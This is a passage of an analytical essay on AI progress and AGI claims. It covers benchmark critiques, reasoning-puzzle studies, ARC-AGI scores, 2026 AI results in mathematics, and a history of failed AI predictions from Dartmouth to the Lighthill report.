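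Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature*. They first attack the third premise, arguing that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that companies increasingly train for them. Chen and colleagues had cited success on the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, as evidence. The critics answer that Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot, reportedly passed a version of that test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. That is a good reason to distrust the Turing test, but it does not explain how one model can write software, translate and prove theorems.

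Their second objection is that similar behavior can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people and then did so with pictures they had never seen, yet nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. The critics also cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

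These examples show that a few matching answers are weak evidence of a shared ability, not that behavior is the wrong kind of evidence. We know how limited the pigeons are because they fail at other tasks, and the researchers found the models' overconfidence by examining their answers in uncertain cases. A hidden difference in mechanism matters to this dispute mainly because it predicts failures that a broader test could reveal.

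The third objection is that people who declare AGI achieved have changed its meaning. The critics appeal to a definition by Legg and Hutter from 2007, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematical form it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so that simpler environments count for more. This supports the complaint that benchmarks cover too few situations. But the formula contains only an agent's results and nothing about how it gets them. A statistical approximation that did well in enough environments would be highly intelligent by the critics' own chosen definition, which undercuts the slogan that statistical approximation is not general intelligence.

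Their empirical objections are stronger, though some are now dated. They wrote that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's jobs confirm much of the last point. They also dismissed AI proofs of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, partly because some had stayed open through neglect. But mathematicians had tried for more than a century to prove the Riemann hypothesis before a Claude model helped to prove it in November 2026. Finally, they cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. A low figure could mean that the models are not generally intelligent, or only that companies are slow to use them.

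### Weak points in the argument from trends

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for work that matters, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. With $\beta=1$ in METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks, which is close to METR's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview. The same curve implies 95 percent success only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 10 minutes. The last two figures are extrapolations, since METR has too few short tasks to measure such high reliability.

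The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that software scores them automatically, none involves other agents, and few penalize a mistake heavily. METR itself found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes a standard set of tests. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures of capability and found none on the one that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

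In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with records of work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. That gap is only about five doublings, so it alone would delay the forecasts by less than three years, even at METR's slowest rate. Naam's more important claim is that the length of tasks models could handle in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

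OpenAI's other figures are harder to reconcile with slow growth. In March, its agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Most likely, models are quickly gaining the ability to do long tasks some of the time, but are more slowly becoming reliable enough for people to stop checking their work. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs that reliability, but a research team that can run twenty attempts and test the results may not. This is one reason AI research could speed up well before most other work.

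Many of the people who produce and publicize the trends have a stake in them. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed for the best time-horizon scores, and investors watch the chart for signs that the boom will continue. METR takes no money from the major AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. These interests don't make the measurements false, but they are a reason to give more weight to data that outsiders can check than to a chief executive's predicted date for AGI.

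Trend lines don't show which horizon or loss would count as AGI, so forecasters have to decide, and they can change that decision as models improve. Skeptics can likewise add a requirement each time a model meets the last one. Legg's forecast is less open to either kind of change because he described a test in advance, but someone would have to assemble its thousands of tasks and run it before the end of 2027.

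## Whether models solve problems unlike their training data

Many skeptics hold that today's models only match patterns. If so, the models' results should get worse as problems look less like the training data, even when the problems are no harder. Since 2024 researchers have tested this by altering familiar questions, making puzzles longer and inventing new kinds of task. In 2026 unsolved problems in mathematics provided another test, because the training data could not contain their solutions.

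### School math with the details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on variations of questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade school math questions that need only the four basic operations. The researchers, nearly all at Apple, suspected that some of GSM8K's test questions had leaked into models' training data. They turned 100 of these questions into templates with adjustable names and numbers and produced 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. Every version of a question took the same steps to solve, so a model that had learned the steps should do equally well on all 50 tests.

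For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was higher than the typical score on the altered versions, as one would expect if the models had trained on some of the originals. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers made more.

The researchers also found it suspicious that a model's score varied so much from one test to another, by around 15 percentage points in one case. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly won't get exactly 80 out of 100 every time. Its score has a standard deviation of

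$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 points, and over 50 tests its best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points. Luck could therefore produce the whole spread, but it is a much less likely explanation for so many models doing better on the originals.

The most damaging test added a remark to each question that looked relevant but wasn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested lost accuracy on questions like this, and the worst lost more than 65 percent. Several models did no better after receiving eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models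 were copying steps from their training data, in which nearly every number in a question is needed for the answer.

Children sometimes make the same mistake. In a French study from 1979, researchers told young pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the pupils combined the numbers and gave an answer. They were following a habit that works on ordinary school questions, and the models' mistake can fairly be described the same way, but nobody concluded that the children would never learn to reason. The models' weakness also varied with their ability. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, did almost as well on the altered questions as on the originals, although irrelevant remarks still lowered the accuracy of even o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

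### Puzzles with a thousand moves

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether this let them handle harder versions of a problem whose rules stay the same. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which the Tufts researchers later gave to robots, here with disks on pegs instead of blocks. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, and the shortest solution takes

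$$2^n-1$$

moves. That is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, but models began to fail at around 8 disks, and with enough disks every model's accuracy fell to about zero. The other puzzles showed the same pattern. As the models approached collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The collapse came at roughly the same point even when the researchers included the solution procedure in the question, so that a model only had to carry it out.

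*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared within days and whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiment tested whether models could write out long answers more than whether they could reason. Models had to list every move. If a move takes 10 tokens, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which does not. A model that works out the moves first and then writes them again would reach the limit sooner. This is a good explanation for failures on the largest puzzles, but not for failures with 8 disks, where the solution needs only about 2,500 tokens.

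The reply also found that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, so a score of zero on those puzzles is not evidence about the model's ability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and usually broke a rule after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise. If so, the model's success depended on how often the puzzle appeared in its training data.

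The third objection is that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one follows from a simple rule. If errors compound as LeCun argues, a model that gets 99.9 percent of its moves right will complete all 1,023 moves for 10 disks only 36 percent of the time. A small, steady error rate would therefore produce a collapse even in a system that had learned the rule. But a steady rate would not explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10, so something about the larger puzzle made even its early moves less reliable.

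A person who had to solve the 10-disk puzzle would probably write a program, since a few lines of code can print the moves for any number of disks. The *Comment* therefore recommends accepting different kinds of answer, so that a test can separate knowing a procedure from carrying it out by hand. Whether using a program counts as the model's own success matters a great deal to someone studying what neural networks compute internally, but very little to an employer.

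In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed most of the criticism of the Apple paper as nitpicking. He thinks the paper confirmed a weakness that neural networks have had for almost three decades, poor handling of distribution shift, a difference in kind between the training cases and later ones. He compared it with a result he had discussed with Ernest Davis that models did badly on contest problems when researchers tested them within hours of the contest, before developers could train on similar material. He also quoted a software engineer's summary that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems," a claim that was tested over the next eighteen months.

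### Skill and the speed of learning it

François Chollet had argued in 2019 that most AI tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and reserved the word "intelligence" for the second. Developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to learn checkers. In a simplified form, Chollet's measure is

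$$\text{intelligence}\;\approx\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

Two systems with the same test score can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice as the other.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. In one simple task, the first grid of each pair contains several blue outlines, and the second is the same except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. The solver then gets a new grid and has at most two attempts to produce the matching one, with every square correct. Each task has its own rule, based only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The tasks that decide the official score stay hidden.

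| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% (2020); GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3 preview: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Reasoning models: below 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model: 0.5% | Best model: 81.2% (November 2026) |

For five years, results on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark supported the skeptics, because models grew enormously while their scores barely moved. Then a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The second version keeps the format but uses harder rules, although each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts. The third replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal. Its score also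 depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, which makes it a more direct measure of efficiency.

The time from the release of an ARC-AGI version to a score above 80 percent fell from five years to eleven months and then to eight months. Models that only repeated stored answers could not have done this, because the test tasks are hidden and use new rules. But Chollet's formula divides by experience, and companies can train on huge numbers of similar puzzles. OpenAI trained its o3 preview on part of the public ARC set. ARC-AGI-3 scores count the actions a model takes in a game but not its practice before the test, while most people who play the games have never practiced anything like them. The scores are good evidence that models can infer new rules from little information, but weaker evidence that they learn as efficiently as people do.

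Each time models have come to score highly on a version of ARC, the result has also refuted a prediction of the simplest pattern-matching account, that models cannot cope with a new rule. A more careful skeptic can still claim that they cope only with new rules of a familiar kind. Testing this claim requires problems that are hard for everyone and whose solutions no developer could have prepared.

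### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems can test whether models solve problems unlike their training data. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

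In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that if a polynomial function changes volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, which makes it reversible near every point, then another polynomial function reverses it everywhere. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook explains that the counterexample, a function from three-dimensional space to itself, is reversible near every point but has no polynomial function that reverses it everywhere. Cook denies that Claude solved anything, calling it an inanimate tool in a mathematician's hand, like a piece of chalk.

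OpenAI's much larger release of October 6 contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, from a list of about 4,000 that the company had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63 percent of the 372 fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27 percent. Complete computer-checked proofs in the language Lean accompanied 42 percent. OpenAI had to withdraw three papers, and Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that none had a Lean proof. The model worked mostly from a single prompt, without a mathematician steering it, and used about as much computing per solution as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per solution.

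The best-known result was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line, where the real part is $\tfrac12$. If that is true, the formula mathematicians use to estimate the number of primes below $x$ has an error of at most about $\sqrt{x}$, apart from factors that grow slowly. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above $\tfrac78$, which limits the error to about $x^{7/8}$. There are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. The full hypothesis would limit the error there to about $10^{12}$, while the October result limits it to about $10^{21}$. This is a much weaker limit, but nobody had previously been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

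Another paper in the release answered the question of whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by finding a formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula, though it depends on two other new results from the same release.

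djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Frequency of mention is a rough guide to importance, but it does not depend on which problems the AI companies chose to advertise.

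The count also bears on whether AI succeeds mainly by trial and error. Trial and error works best for finding counterexamples, because a program can generate candidates and test each one. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's release. Most of the results are proofs that something holds in every case, which testing examples can't establish.

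### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a different result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. On November 20, Alpöge published a proof.

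CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since childhood and chose the direction. The starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. For example, $(x-3)^2$ is zero twice at $x=3$. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros counted in this way, so if it has a zero of multiplicity $m$ at each of $N$ solutions,

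$$N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

A high multiplicity therefore strongly limits the number of solutions. Mathematicians detect multiplicity with derivatives, since $(x-3)^2$ and its derivative, $2(x-3)$, are both zero at 3. However, whole numbers have no derivatives.

In the note that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says he thought of combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, in which each step imitates one unit of multiplicity. Alpöge writes that Claude then far outpaced him. For example, Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ steps for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so the chain's length grows with the problem. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such moments. According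 to CzechCrunch, he says he has little expertise in the branch of mathematics the proof depends on.

The resulting Lean proof had 17 million lines. Because Lean checked it, readers do not have to trust the author or the model, though someone still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* reports that the organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. It also describes how some AI skeptics promoted a physics student's mistaken claim that the proof had a fatal flaw.

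Alpöge had released no readable explanation. His attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop," according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof did not explain "why" at all. But much of the length was padding, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the Lean code soon shrank to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in an extreme version, and that leading mathematicians were starting to understand it.

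Others have checked the proof, but not Alpöge's account of how the work was divided, which is the only one. He works for the company that makes Claude and wrote the day after the company went public, though he has rejected a cynical reading of the timing. If his account is roughly right, Cook's comparison with chalk fails, because chalk doesn't supply steps that the mathematician hadn't thought of.

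### Recombination and search

The mathematical results rule out the simplest form of the skeptics' claim, that language models solve only "already solved problems." The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Mowshowitz describes it as a different approach in an unfinished 940-page manuscript, so it does not explain Alpöge and Claude's result.

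A better version of the claim is that the models recombine what people have already discovered. There is direct evidence for this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The trick and two papers that used it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that many of the October papers joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, drawing on more knowledge than any one person has. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

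Much of what mathematicians do is also recombination of this sort. Sauer introduced the trick by saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again, yet he still called the model's solutions "deeply creative." In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Only a new type of mathematics would go beyond recombination. If finding a new connection counts as mere pattern matching, then so does much celebrated human work, and the term no longer describes a limit specific to machines.

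Even when every technique in a proof is already known, most of the work lies in choosing which to use at each step. If a proof needs 50 steps and a mathematician could reasonably try any of 10 techniques at each one, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. As with AlphaGo's moves, a model has to learn in training which few are worth trying, so "search" describes only part of the process. The October results required only a modest amount of computing, which also suggests that search was not the whole process.

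It is harder to say whether the models have produced new concepts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could use them for all sorts of new things. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined, because developers train the models to find answers and not to help people understand them. In the same article, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney says that mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. He contrasts this with AI's huge progress a month later on Hadamard matrices, grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, which came without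 any indication of how it had been achieved.

OpenAI reported results on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems it tried, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that it did not publish the failures. The solved problems may have been the ones that existing techniques could solve. A list of the failures would help test this, because the recombination account would gain support if people later solved many of them with a genuinely new concept. This concern applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out after the proof.

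### The comparison with Deep Blue

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were drawing the wrong conclusions from it. He said that AI had not done it alone, that it had relied on resources that exist only in mathematics, and that success there might not carry over to anything else. He compared the moment to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, through an astonishing use of special-purpose brute force that did not generalize to much.

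Marcus's first point is right about this proof, since Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work, and Claude's unaided attempt in August had failed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as an early case of "centaur science," in which people and machines discover together what neither could have found alone. But Marcus's point doesn't apply to most of OpenAI's October results, for which people chose the problems and the model did the rest. Marcus also infers from Alpöge's involvement that AGI has not arrived. That follows only under a demanding definition of AGI, since almost no human could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone either.

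His second point is about Lean and Mathlib. Over several years, hundreds of people had built Mathlib's more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Lean checks proofs and exposes errors, which makes AI results in mathematics far more reliable, but it does not supply the ideas. Aaronson noted on the day of the Riemann proof that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Even so, more than half of the problems in OpenAI's release lacked a complete Lean proof.

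Deep Blue is a poor comparison for how these systems work. Its programmers built it for chess, and it could not have played checkers. Its specialized chips examined about 200 million positions a second, using evaluation rules that people had largely written by hand. The model behind the October release produced results in most areas of mathematics, and Claude is a general language model that also writes software and research papers. In Chollet's terms, these models have skill at a very wide range of tasks rather than one, after far more practice than any person could have.

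The comparison with chess is more useful as a warning against inferring too much from the results. In 1997 many people took chess as a measure of general intelligence, but a machine mastered it without most of the abilities they associated with the game. The same could be true of proving theorems. Mathematicians have written down an enormous amount of their knowledge, and developers can automatically reward a model for every correct proof. So the 2026 results show that models can solve new problems in a field where they have trained heavily. The results are much less informative about fields where training data are scarce or nobody can check answers quickly, and Epoch AI's tests of office work suggest that models' judgment in such fields is still uneven.

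Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and he was right. Yudkowsky mostly agrees about where these methods work but finds it alarming. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can definitely be tested, and he thinks that includes making AI better at making AI. They disagree about how many problems the methods cover. The methods work for software that has tests and for making a training program run faster. Drug trials are tests too, but they are so slow that a model would get very few rewards to learn from.

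Physics falls between the two, because its theories are mathematical but experiments decide which are right. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed. Physicists have tried for much longer without success, so this is weak evidence of a limit. The stronger point is that showing such a theory to be true would take observations, since Lean could confirm only that it was consistent.

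## Predicted breakthroughs since the 1950s

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. AI now proves such theorems in large numbers, but this came almost sixty years after the deadline. Skeptics cite such misses as a reason to discount today's forecasts. But several of the famous predictions have been misquoted, and some people who predicted that machines would fail have been just as wrong.

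### Dartmouth and the ten-year predictions

McCarthy et al. (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for money to bring ten men together for two months. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They predicted "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, though later writers sometimes describe the proposal as a plan to solve AI in a summer. The prediction rested on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

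The 1956 meeting achieved little directly. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 requested, so late that most people already had summer plans. They came for short periods that did not all overlap, and "there was no real joint work." The forecast had assumed a group working together all summer, so nobody really tested it. But Muehlhauser reports in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that McCarthy gave a simpler explanation in 2006: AI was harder than they had thought.

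Simon and Newell made much more specific predictions in a joint talk, which Simon delivered at a banquet in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The talk was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Besides the theorem, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition," and would write music that critics considered beautiful. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

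Simon and Newell based their predictions on a handful of working programs. Their own program found proofs of known theorems in logic, another at the University of Illinois composed music, a third played fairly good checkers, and several had been programmed with "the rudiments of chess." They admitted that successful examples were "still very few," but they thought they had found the general method, which was to search for solutions with rules of thumb, as people do.

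A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years later than predicted. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but it is debatable whether that theorem was important enough to fulfill the prediction. Most psychological theories were never written as programs. At least one person recognized the chess mistake at the time. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess."

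### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network. After about 50 attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was paying for the research, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

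That sentence was a reporter's account of what the Navy expected, though people often attribute it to Rosenblatt. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt himself as saying that it would be possible to build conscious brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line." He gave no date, so nobody can say that the prediction has failed. The newspaper also reported that later perceptrons would recognize people and translate speech instantly. Neural networks now do both, but took more than fifty years to do them well.

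The simplest perceptron had a serious limit. With two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>t$$

and 0 otherwise. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is on. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be greater than $t$, and $t$ cannot be negative, since the output must be 0 when both inputs are off. But $w_1+w_2$ is then also greater than $t$, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this.

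Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this and other limits in a 1969 book. A network with more layers can solve the problem easily, but they gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the theory to such networks would be "sterile." Funding for neural network research then almost disappeared. Every leading AI model today is a network with many layers.

### What Simon and Minsky said about human-level machines

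Skeptics most often quote Simon's claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." They usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like AGI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs.

Simon's remark about comparative advantage was a forecast about which jobs people and machines would do. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs trenches twice as fast, it makes sense to give the machine the accounts and the person the trenches, although the machine is better at both. Even with this remark, Simon's forecast about what machines would be able to do was wrong. He did foresee which work would be hardest to automate, including handling objects in rough surroundings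 and serving people face to face.

In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an explosion of progress. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

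The most extreme prediction of the period appeared in *Life* magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky reportedly said it would then reach genius level within months. Darrach wrote that many of Minsky's colleagues thought this too hopeful and asked for 15 years.

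Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to distrust the article. It describes the robot Shakey rolling down corridors and searching rooms, but Bert Raphael, who helped lead the project, said his team never demonstrated anything for the reporter because it was changing computers at the time. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Turing "Ronald." Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, so Minsky's view in 1970 is unknown.

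Critics can cite Minsky's 1967 book instead of the disputed quotation. In it, he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved." Many of his colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years.

### Machine translation

On January 7, 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the project's leader, Leon Dostert, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence," electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact."

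The program knew 250 words and six rules, one of which dealt with word order. To turn the Russian *gyeneral mayor* into "major general," the researchers attached a code to each word, and the pair of codes made the computer swap them. Dostert thought that about a hundred rules might be enough to translate scientific writing in general. Newspapers recognized how small the experiment was (Hutchins 2004) but repeated the forecast.

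Ordinary text was far less orderly than the chosen sentences. In 1964 the US government asked a committee called ALPAC to assess machine translation. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had argued with McCarthy about AI in public in 1961 and come away "not at all converted." ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reproduces four programs' translations of an article about space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets," and two left unclear whether a plant was an onion or a bow. In tests on physics texts, people reading raw machine translations were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. After eight years of work, the Georgetown group still needed people to correct the output, which took slightly longer than translating from scratch.

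ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation was not "in immediate prospect" and called the early demonstrations "deceptively encouraging." Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor, but objects that the committee compared unfinished general systems with a demonstration built for a few particular sentences. The committee also considered only the needs of the US government, which already had more translators than it could use. The report ended most American funding for about twenty years and convinced many people that machine translation was hopeless.

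The committee itself thought research should continue for scientific reasons. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was sure that automatic translation would work one day but thought the machine would first have to "understand" the text. Machine translation eventually became good through training on enormous collections of text, and people still disagree about whether the programs understand anything.

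### The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to review AI. His report came out in 1973 and found that the field had not delivered what its leaders had promised. Its best argument was about combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking $d$ moves ahead means considering roughly

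$$35^d$$

sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can look less than two moves further, since $35^2$ is already 1,225. Lighthill made the same complaint about programs that prove theorems. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, quotes him as saying that the explosion kept "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power."

Lighthill was right about the programs of 1973, which relied heavily on search. But the argument is much weaker against a program that learns which few of the 35 moves are worth considering. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he also predicted that within 25 years researchers would give up on the part of AI that tried to build general-purpose robots and to connect engineering with the study of the brain. They did not. Lighthill spent 39 working days on his review, and Agar found that the research council had steered it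 from the start.

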